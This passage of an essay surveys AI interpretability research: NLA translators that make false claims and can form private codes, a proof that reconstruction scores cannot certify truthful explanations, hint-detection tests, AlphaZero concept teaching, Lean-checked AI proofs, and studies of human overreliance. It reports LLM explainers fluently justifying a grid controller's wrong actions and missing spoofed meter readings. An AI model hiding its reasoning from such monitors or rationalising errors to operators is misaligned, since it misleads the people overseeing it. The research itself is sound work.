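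Unsupported claims made up 93 percent of the total for the smallest target model, which has 7 billion parameters, and 76 percent for the two largest, which have 27 and 70 billion. Most outside tests of NLAs, including Denamganaï's, have used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. These tests may understate how well translators would work with a model such as Claude, though false claims were still common with the 70-billion-parameter model.

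### Why no reconstruction score can settle the question

Denamganaï proved that lowering reconstruction error can't guarantee truer explanations, however low the error gets. If an NLA's explanations are all true, one program could swap the words "Texas" and "California" in everything the verbalizer writes, and a second could swap them back before the text reaches the reconstructor. The reconstructor would receive the same text as before, so every rebuilt activation and every score would be unchanged. But a person reading the text between the two swaps would read the false explanation that Dallas made the model think of California.

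The same works for any relabelling that can be undone, including one that replaces every true claim with a false one. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and s the relabelling, then

(R after undoing s) applied to (s after V) = R applied to V

The score depends only on the full round trip into words and back, not on whether the words are true when read as ordinary English. Even a perfect score therefore can't guarantee that someone reading the explanations will learn the truth.

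The proof doesn't show that training produces such NLAs. Among the NLAs people train, those with higher scores could still be more truthful on average. The warm start and the penalty that keep explanations readable also make a complete change of vocabulary unlikely.

But the warm start can teach the verbalizer to write falsehoods. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the finished explanations depend on the guesses that Claude supplies at that stage. In one version, they had Claude make implausible statements about the text, which barely lowered the reconstruction score. A judge rated only 0.7 percent of the resulting NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for a normal NLA. Reinforcement learning had raised the implausible NLA's figure from 0.08 percent and lowered the normal NLA's from 21 percent. If accurate reconstruction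 required plausible claims, training should have brought the two figures much closer together without making the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

Real explanations also contain many claims that the reconstructor does not need, as in Šekrst and Geld's example. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from explanations by the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. The score dropped noticeably for only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist.

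A verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a small private code without being rewarded for it. Dingeto found this in all five ordinary training runs in an artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. The verbalizer wrote false words that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same text, most of the dependence on false words disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained.

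Private codes don't explain the poor results in the line-ups, though, because both NLAs failed and only Gemma's showed signs of a code. Denamganaï had each model's reconstructor read explanations of the other model's activations. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own on the explanations of Qwen's activations. On the explanations of Gemma's activations, Gemma's reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points, but only with the original wording.

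### Did the hint cause the answer?

Readers can find out whether a user asked about trademarks by reading the transcript. An NLA would be more valuable if it could reveal something about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't show, such as whether a hint caused an answer.

In Denamganaï's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. On one question it chose B without a hint. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured D, it switched to D, so the hint had caused the answer. In the control, the prompt said the professor favoured B, and the model chose B, as it had without the hint. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted letter. Only the run without a hint, which no reader saw, shows which answer the hint caused. Other prompts hid the hint in fake metadata or in the code of a grading program, or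 told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

A linear probe on the activation could often distinguish answers that the hint had caused from answers that it had not. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly about 73 percent of the time for Qwen. For Gemma, it did so 87 percent of the time on one set of questions and 76 percent on another. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

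None of the NLAs' 465 explanations for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. Readers of the explanations never gained more than 8 percent.

In Denamganaï's study, hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints usually pointed to the right one, because the model usually knew the answer. So a reader who knew the subject could score 0.82 on general-knowledge questions without learning anything about the model. To rule this out, Denamganaï also looked only at cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option, and the explanations helped no more in those cases.

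The probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of this distinction, whereas the verbalizer was not told what to look for. An auditor who already suspects hints can train a probe, but an NLA is supposed to help when nobody has thought of them. The NLA did not help here, although its explanations covered only one position in the text, and explanations of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

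Activation oracles did no better on this test. Denamganaï gave one oracle the general request "Describe this text" instead of asking it about hints, so the result doesn't show how well the oracle would answer a direct question.

Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. A judge read the NLA's explanation and estimated whether the square had caused the model's mistake. The judge's estimates improved for the first 100 rounds of training, then stopped improving, and no change to the NLA's design helped.

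Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript for predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe counts against this explanation, at least for the models and hints in that experiment, because the activation contained the information but the verbalizer left it out.

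### Where a correct explanation comes from

A translator can give a correct explanation without having read the target model. Denamganaï reports that Millicent Li and colleagues found that a reader with only the transcript could pass existing tests of translators, and that translators often reported what they themselves knew. The same doubt arose in the audit of the model organism, whose verbalizer started with the organism's own knowledge. Denamganaï's experiments can't separate what a verbalizer read in the activation from what it already knew.

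Studies that ask models about their own internal states face the same difficulty. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some sorted examples and asked it to sort new ones. The model did fairly well, which the researchers took as a sign of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that a simple classifier matched or beat the model when trained only on the lists of numbers that represent the input words before the first layer processes them. The model could therefore have sorted the sentences by their content.

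In another experiment, Singh and colleagues asked models whether someone had tampered with their activations. The models often said yes when only the prompt was pushing them towards some concept. They seemed to notice something unusual but not its cause. Both experiments tested models' reports about themselves rather than separate translators, but they show why a test of a translator needs a comparison that uses only the text.

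Bazzani and Mossing compared how accurately Qwen3-8B answers questions from a text and from an NLA's explanations of its own activations. They asked it to estimate a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations. The explanations apparently brought out information that was in Qwen's activations but that it could not report when given the text.

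Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The clues were therefore in the text, and an auditor with access to Opus would need the NLA less. An auditor has no stronger model to use when the target model is the strongest one available, so this kind of result would be most valuable for the models that researchers have tested least.

### Attempts to reduce false claims

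More training did not reduce the share of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed flat during training, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, it rose as reconstruction improved.

Long training can also remove useful information from explanations. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 rounds. Scores on every test rose a great deal in the first 100, but scores on two tests later fell even though reconstruction kept improving. One was the test about when a book was written, and the other was a test of whether explanations named a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing down its reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing think training may replace details useful to an auditor with details useful to the reconstructor.

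Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reward. An ordinary reconstructor has to guess a single activation, so some true information earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each one unit long, and an explanation correctly narrows this to right or left. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which also averages 2.

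Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the explanation now helps by ruling out "up". In tests on three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward could still favour unsupported wording, because it too depends on how well the text predicts an activation.

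A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the text and with likely continuations of it. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, since a vague claim is harder to get wrong. One explanation had mentioned a university's Korean club and its cultural lunches, though it named the wrong university. With the reward, it became one about an "academic event or presentation announcement". When they added the reward only for a final 50 rounds, the claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

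They also fed activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions in the text to the verbalizer. This helped because some information, including certain secret words that researchers had trained models to conceal, is easier to read in earlier layers. The combined version beat the original on most tests, but not on the one about hints.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims but told the judge to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. Better training won't remove this limitation. An NLA could become reliable about the text while its statements about the model's intentions stayed as doubtful as before, and a reader might trust those statements more because everything else was correct.

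Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the translator's work into two stages. One model reconstructs the original text from an activation, and another answers questions using only the reconstructed text. People can read the reconstruction to see whether a mistake in the answer was already there. During training, the first model learned to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, details, names and numbers.

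Zhao and colleagues tested this on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes. Their system invented a patient's name in 10 percent of cases, while three translators that answered questions directly from the activation did so in 87 to 99 percent. The system got the name right in only 3 percent, so most of the improvement came from leaving names out. A doctor would be better off with a missing name than a wrong one. But the preference training lowered the system's accuracy on the patient's sex from 96 to 70 percent, no better than answering without any information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their system with an NLA.

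Dingeto proposes checking individual claims with probes. A probe can only detect what is readable in an activation, so the method, called RECAP, retrains the target model to keep chosen content readable, such as which of 64 words occurred recently. A new probe, trained on the retrained model, then checks what the verbalizer writes. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the retraining.

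Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaced true words in explanations with false ones, choosing replacements that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87 percent of the drop in score that a false word would normally cause. In the retrained model, the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95 percent of the time. In the ordinary model it did no better than guessing, so the check depends on both the retraining and the probe.

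This protection covers only content that someone chose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better in the retrained model than in the ordinary one. The chosen content also becomes less readable within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developers continue the special training. A probe can confirm that an activation contains something without showing that the model uses it. When Dingeto directly altered the retrained model's activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

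## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

Translators such as NLAs put a model's internal states into words, and the hard part is checking whether the words are accurate. In an earlier project, researchers mostly from Google DeepMind tried to pass on knowledge from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, using puzzles instead of words. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers extracted concepts from the program's activations, turned them into chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters.

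AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, the earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not already have.

### From activations to puzzles

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search examines many lines of play and chooses the most promising one, so people can compare it with the many lines it rejected.

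Schut and colleagues assumed that the program prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. A direction is a list of weights that gives each position a score, as a linear probe does. They looked for weights v that satisfy

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected) at every move compared

where z is the activation for a position. The minimising favours directions in which most weights are zero. (A list of nothing but zeros would also meet the condition, so the calculation has to rule that out.) If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

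Here are some invented activations of only two numbers each:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After the second move | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

The weights (1, 0) work because they give the chosen line scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected line 1 and 2. The weights (0, 1) fail at the second move, where the rejected line scores 3 and the chosen line 2. The weights (1, 1) also work, but their sizes add up to 2 instead of 1, so the calculation selects (1, 0). A real activation in the layers that Schut and colleagues chose has 16,384 numbers.

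Many of the resulting directions were useless because they applied to a single position or represented something players already knew. The researchers therefore tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. They chose a version from partway through training that rarely picked the same move as the finished program in positions embodying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

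The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and measured how well the activations from each set could reproduce a concept's direction. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games consistently reproduced it better, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 initial concepts, about 17 would survive both filters.

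"Novel" here means that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, which doesn't prove that no player has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept that passes this test can still be closely related to a familiar one, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but reports their results anonymously. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied them alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

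| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still fairly unlikely to be luck, because if rises and falls were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be rises only about 5 percent of the time.

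The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may start looking for surprising moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for such moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the program that learned from examples, but not for the grandmasters.

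### A detour with a bishop

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two on a concept that involves provoking a weakness. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first makes a threat with the bishop, Black answers by advancing a pawn, and the bishop then retreats to the same square. The detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen (nine points by players' usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six together) and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved, so its value depends on the pawn's position, just as the value of watering the seedling depended on the lamp.

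Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in one of the last, because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

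### Teaching without words

The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues wrote that the bishop concept seems to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, but that description would fit many plans in chess. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, because the words come from those ideas.

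Teaching by example avoids the confabulation that spoils many verbal translations, because the moves come directly from the program's search. But it is unclear exactly what the players learned. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in certain kinds of position, which is evidence of some understanding, but much weaker evidence that they had grasped the concept the direction represents.

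The study also does not fully establish that AlphaZero uses the new concepts taught to the grandmasters, because the researchers intervened only on themes that people had already labelled. When they strengthened the direction for one of those themes in AlphaZero's activations, the program solved more puzzles on that theme.

Chess is also an unusually favourable subject. Grandmasters have spent decades learning to see a position as a few meaningful chunks, where a beginner would see some thirty separate pieces, so four examples may be enough to show them a pattern. AlphaZero's results show how well it plays, whereas in most fields it is harder to confirm that the machine is right.

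Even a correct concept may not help in a real game. AlphaZero assumes that its opponent plays as well as it does, and it doesn't favor quick wins over slow ones. A person plays against a clock, gets tired, and may do better with a simpler plan. The study measured only puzzle answers, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

### A tutor that keeps track of its pupil

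The preprint suggests letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, to find out why a plan fails. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) take this idea much further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They propose that a language model should explain itself in a long conversation, gradually work out what its listener knows, and offer help without waiting for the right question. They call this agentic interpretability.

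Been Kim had also worked on the AlphaZero study. One of the proposal's examples is an imaginary chess tutor, which might work out from conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It would then introduce one of its own concepts under an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. New terms slowed readers down in the short experiment by Lage and colleagues, but a tutor could return to the same term for weeks.

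A model that teaches chess well may still be poor at explaining how it works itself. Kim and colleagues compare language models to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the grammar rules behind them. They concede that conversation is not the best tool for investigating a model that may be deceptive, and suggest questioning such a model while researchers change its internal states. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with whatever the interventions revealed.

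Conversations are also hard to reproduce and compare, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge and as Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. Suppose two people ask a model why it refuses certain requests. One asks for examples and the other for a general rule, and they get different accounts, partly because their questions differed. A third person then has no single explanation to examine. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation. Others could check that summary, but the conversation would still not be repeatable.

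The objection is weaker against the method than against any one conversation. Two lessons with a human tutor are never identical either, but researchers can still find out whether tutoring works. They could randomly assign people to a conversation or a fixed written explanation, then ask everyone to predict what the model will do with new inputs. Kim and colleagues suggest such prediction tests and, for chess, checking whether the player's rating rises. An average result would not show whether the model's explanation to a particular listener contained a false claim, so people would still need to check important claims separately.

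Nobody seems to have published such a trial with people yet. Kim and colleagues recommend using language models as stand-in listeners during development, because human studies are slow and expensive. In a related test, *Agentic-imodels* (2026) examined whether language models could interpret simpler statistical models, but it leaves open how far the results apply to human readers. The AlphaZero study gives a reason for caution, because every concept in it had passed a test with a machine learner, but the grandmasters showed no improvement on 5 of the 13.

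### A proof that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, people can rely on a machine's result without learning anything from the machine. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), OpenAI released its own AI-generated proof about four hours later.

The conjecture VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate certain quantities. For a table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and columns, each combines about 2.4 billion billion products in a similar way. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The permanent has only plus signs, and the best known methods for calculating it need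 roughly 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows. If the conjecture is true, no method can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only like n², n³ or any other fixed power of n.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds that the two companies proved. Anthropic's is

steps needed ≥ exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power nᵏ is the same as exp(k · log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) multiplied by c eventually exceeds log n multiplied by k, so the number of steps outgrows every fixed power.

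Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, and that Anthropic said on release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. With Lean, nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is correct. People only have to check that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly, which involves reading a small part of the 73,000 lines.

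This is trust without understanding, but it is better justified than trust in a model that has done well on tests, because the theorem holds for tables of every size.

Understanding such a proof can take much longer than checking it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate but that almost no one had understood any of the results. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an OpenAI model what one key component was supposed to achieve, it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

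### What the certificate leaves out

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested against how AI companies were using famous problems. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can now solve major open problems but object to treating the number of solved problems as the goal.

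They reason that solving problems is a means to understanding and a rough measure of it, as 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports at length. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually meant that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. If a company optimises for solved problems, it can produce solutions without this process, and the number of solved problems is then no longer a good measure of understanding. Reconstruction scores have the same weakness, since an NLA can improve its score without becoming more truthful.

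The medallists also worry about how mathematicians are trained. Teachers set problems so that students develop the abilities they need for research, and a machine's answer doesn't develop those abilities. The view behind the declaration is older than language models. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding."

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, shares the goal but disagrees about the danger. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept arguments too large for one person. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages written over decades. Teams of mathematicians could interpret AI-written proofs in the same way once the proofs exist.

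Moshkovitz's experience gives each side some support. With a model's help, she could extract ideas from a badly written proof, as Nguyen would expect. But it was hard work, and there were 371 other results. The medallists complain that companies rush out solutions without identifying what is new in them. Whether other people will do that work afterwards probably depends on whether they get credit for it once the problem counts as solved.

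VP ≠ VNP also shows why understanding a proof is worth the work. Mathematicians had hoped a proof would help with the more famous question of whether P equals NP. 张 quotes Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, who considers the new techniques powerful but says their range still needs study. The Lean certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but someone has to understand the proof's ideas to find out whether they would work on another problem.

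### Could there be a Lean for explanations?

Lean requires exact statements. "This neuron stands for blue" is too vague to prove or disprove. Someone could make it precise by listing the words that count as blue and saying how high the neuron's output must be at each one. A program could then test the claim on many texts.

But testing a claim about a model proves it only if the tests cover every possible input. The seedling model has only four, so anyone can check a claim about it completely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to test. Interventions have the same limitation. A failed prediction can refute an explanation, but a thousand successful predictions can't guarantee that it holds for every prompt, including the one that mentions 2024.

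The closest equivalent of Lean would be a short claim about a network, with a machine-checked proof that the claim holds for every input. People would only have to read the claim, just as they only have to read the statement of VP ≠ VNP, and the proof could be too long for anyone to follow.

Such a proof would require a claim that is exact and true without exception. The claim that certain neurons detect blue would fail if they fired for nearly all blue things and a few green ones. "Deception" and "suspects a test" are even harder to define in terms of activations, and a proof based on a bad definition would prove the wrong thing.

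## How people respond when a machine's explanation is wrong

Without a machine-checked proof, people have to judge for themselves whether to believe an explanation. Someone supervising a running system may have only seconds to decide.

### An explainer for an electricity grid

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, built a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts supply to match. The program keeps a running estimate of how high demand is, which way it is heading and how much it fluctuates. For every simulated hour, a language model received the program's latest numbers and action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action to an operator.

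For ten consecutive hours, the researchers added 600 megawatts (MW) to the demand readings, as an attacker who had hacked a meter might. The program gives each reading only partial weight, so its estimate drifted more slowly and ended 490 MW too high, about 0.9 percent of the grid's capacity. The researchers repeated this with three explainers, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, and collected 30 explanations. None questioned the readings or suggested checking them. In the tenth hour, when the reading was 52,780 MW and true demand was 52,180 MW, GPT-4o explained the program's increase in supply as a routine response to rising demand.

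It is unclear whether anyone could have spotted the fault from the numbers the explainers received. In the GPT-4o example, the reading was 480 MW above the forecast, and the program is typically off by about 400 MW. Raval and colleagues did not try larger errors or compare the explainers with a simple statistical alarm. They acknowledge that 490 MW may have been too small an error to notice.

The study also covered hours in which the program acted wrongly, meaning that its action went against the next change in demand and its second choice would have gone the right way. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The explanations cited the correct figures but presented the mistake as a way to save costs, smooth out demand or follow the forecast.

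The researchers' instructions encouraged this. They asked the explainer why the program had chosen its action, which assumes the program had a good reason, and told the explainer to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. Raval and colleagues consider such instructions realistic, but they never tried asking whether the action was right. All the cases came from about eight days of data, and the researchers did not record how they picked the cases. Twenty cases per model are too few to show which explainer is worst. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models might do better.

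The test's biggest gap is that no human operators took part. It shows that a language model can write fluent justifications for a machine's errors, but not whether an operator would believe them.

### Seeing inside a simple model

Researchers studied how people react to a model's errors well before language models wrote the explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either eight inputs or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people could see how much each input added to the price, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The two models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so people's answers could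 differ only because of how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the two-input model worked were best at guessing its predictions. Judging by the reported test statistics, someone from this group would guess better than someone from another group about three-quarters of the time. But they did not follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

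People who could see inside the model also did worse when it made a large mistake. For an apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom, the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would pay. People who could see inside the model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. This effect was smaller. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw inside the model would be closer to the inflated price about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In a repeat with 750 people and lower prices, the figure was about 60 percent.

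People who saw the most detail, all eight inputs and their weights, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. Eight variables are more than people can relate at once, though this model only adds its inputs up.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of single predictions instead of whole models. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants got advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and saw how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews was usually highlighted words. For the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person, because no program of the time could write a reasonable one.

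On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 percent right and the AI alone got 84 percent. People got 89 percent right with the AI's advice and 88 percent when the advice came with an explanation of the recommended answer. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone, but the explanations did not improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues separated right advice from wrong and found that, on the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more likely to accept both, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

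Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved people's accuracy on them by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People easily avoided most of these mistakes on their own, so readers may have learned to be suspicious.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Across five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some participants, it also drew its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

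The drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see it. A path in words ("left, up, right …") did not help. When the researchers coloured the drawn path blue from the point where it broke through a wall, none of the 15 people shown it accepted a wrong suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by arguing that people check an AI's answer if the effort seems worthwhile, and that an explanation makes a difference only if it reduces that effort enough. This could account for both sets of results. As an invented example, suppose that a right answer is worth 20 points, each unit of effort subtracts 1 point, and the AI is wrong a fifth of the time.

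- Accepting the answer unchecked is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points.
- Solving the problem alone is worth 20 points minus the effort of solving it.
- Checking the explanation is worth 20 points, minus the effort of checking, minus a fifth of the effort of solving, because one time in five the reader finds an error and has to solve the problem after all.

| Problem | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Accept | Solve | Check |
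|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn path | 1 | 1 | 16 | 19 | 18.8 |
| Large maze, drawn path | 6 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 17.8 |
| Large maze, path in words | 6 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 13.8 |
| Exam question, written argument | 5 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

In the small maze, people do best to solve it themselves, so the explanation hardly matters. In the large maze, checking is the best choice when the path is drawn, but not when it is described in words. The exam question is like the path described in words, because following the argument takes almost as much effort as answering the question. That could be why the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not help people reject wrong advice.

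Higher stakes can also make solving the maze alone the better choice. If a right answer in the large maze is worth 40 points, solving it alone is worth 34 points and accepting the machine's suggestion is worth 32. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

The calculation doesn't explain why some explanations made people accept more wrong answers than they would have with no explanation. To explain that, we have to assume that an explanation can also make an error seem less likely. If the drawn path convinced a reader that the AI was wrong only 5 percent of the time, accepting its answer would seem to be worth 19 points and checking it only 18.7. Explanations can therefore increase errors by making checking seem unnecessary, even though they can also reduce errors by making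 it easier.

The mazes were easy to check because every wrong path visibly crossed a wall. The false account of the electricity program had no such visible flaw, so an operator would have needed a second source of demand figures to find the error.

### Explanations written by language models

Those experiments on readers are several years old, and the explanations they used were mostly highlighted words, drawn paths or human-written arguments. Language models can now argue fluently for almost any answer, and recent experiments with their arguments have had mixed results.

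Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, with answers from an invented chatbot. Adding an explanation raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 67 to 78 percent, and the share of wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. As in the older experiments, people accepted more answers of both kinds, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers.

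Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge an AI's answers to problems from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants had studied the subjects at school but could rarely solve problems this hard. Half of the answers were wrong. An explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60 to 74 percent and of wrong answers from 54 to 58 percent. Only 25 people saw each kind of explanation, and each judged four wrong answers, so chance could easily account for the 4-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers.

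The participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the AI's own written reasoning. But a different model wrote the arguments after the AI had answered, so they could not have been reports of how the AI reached its answer. Readers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

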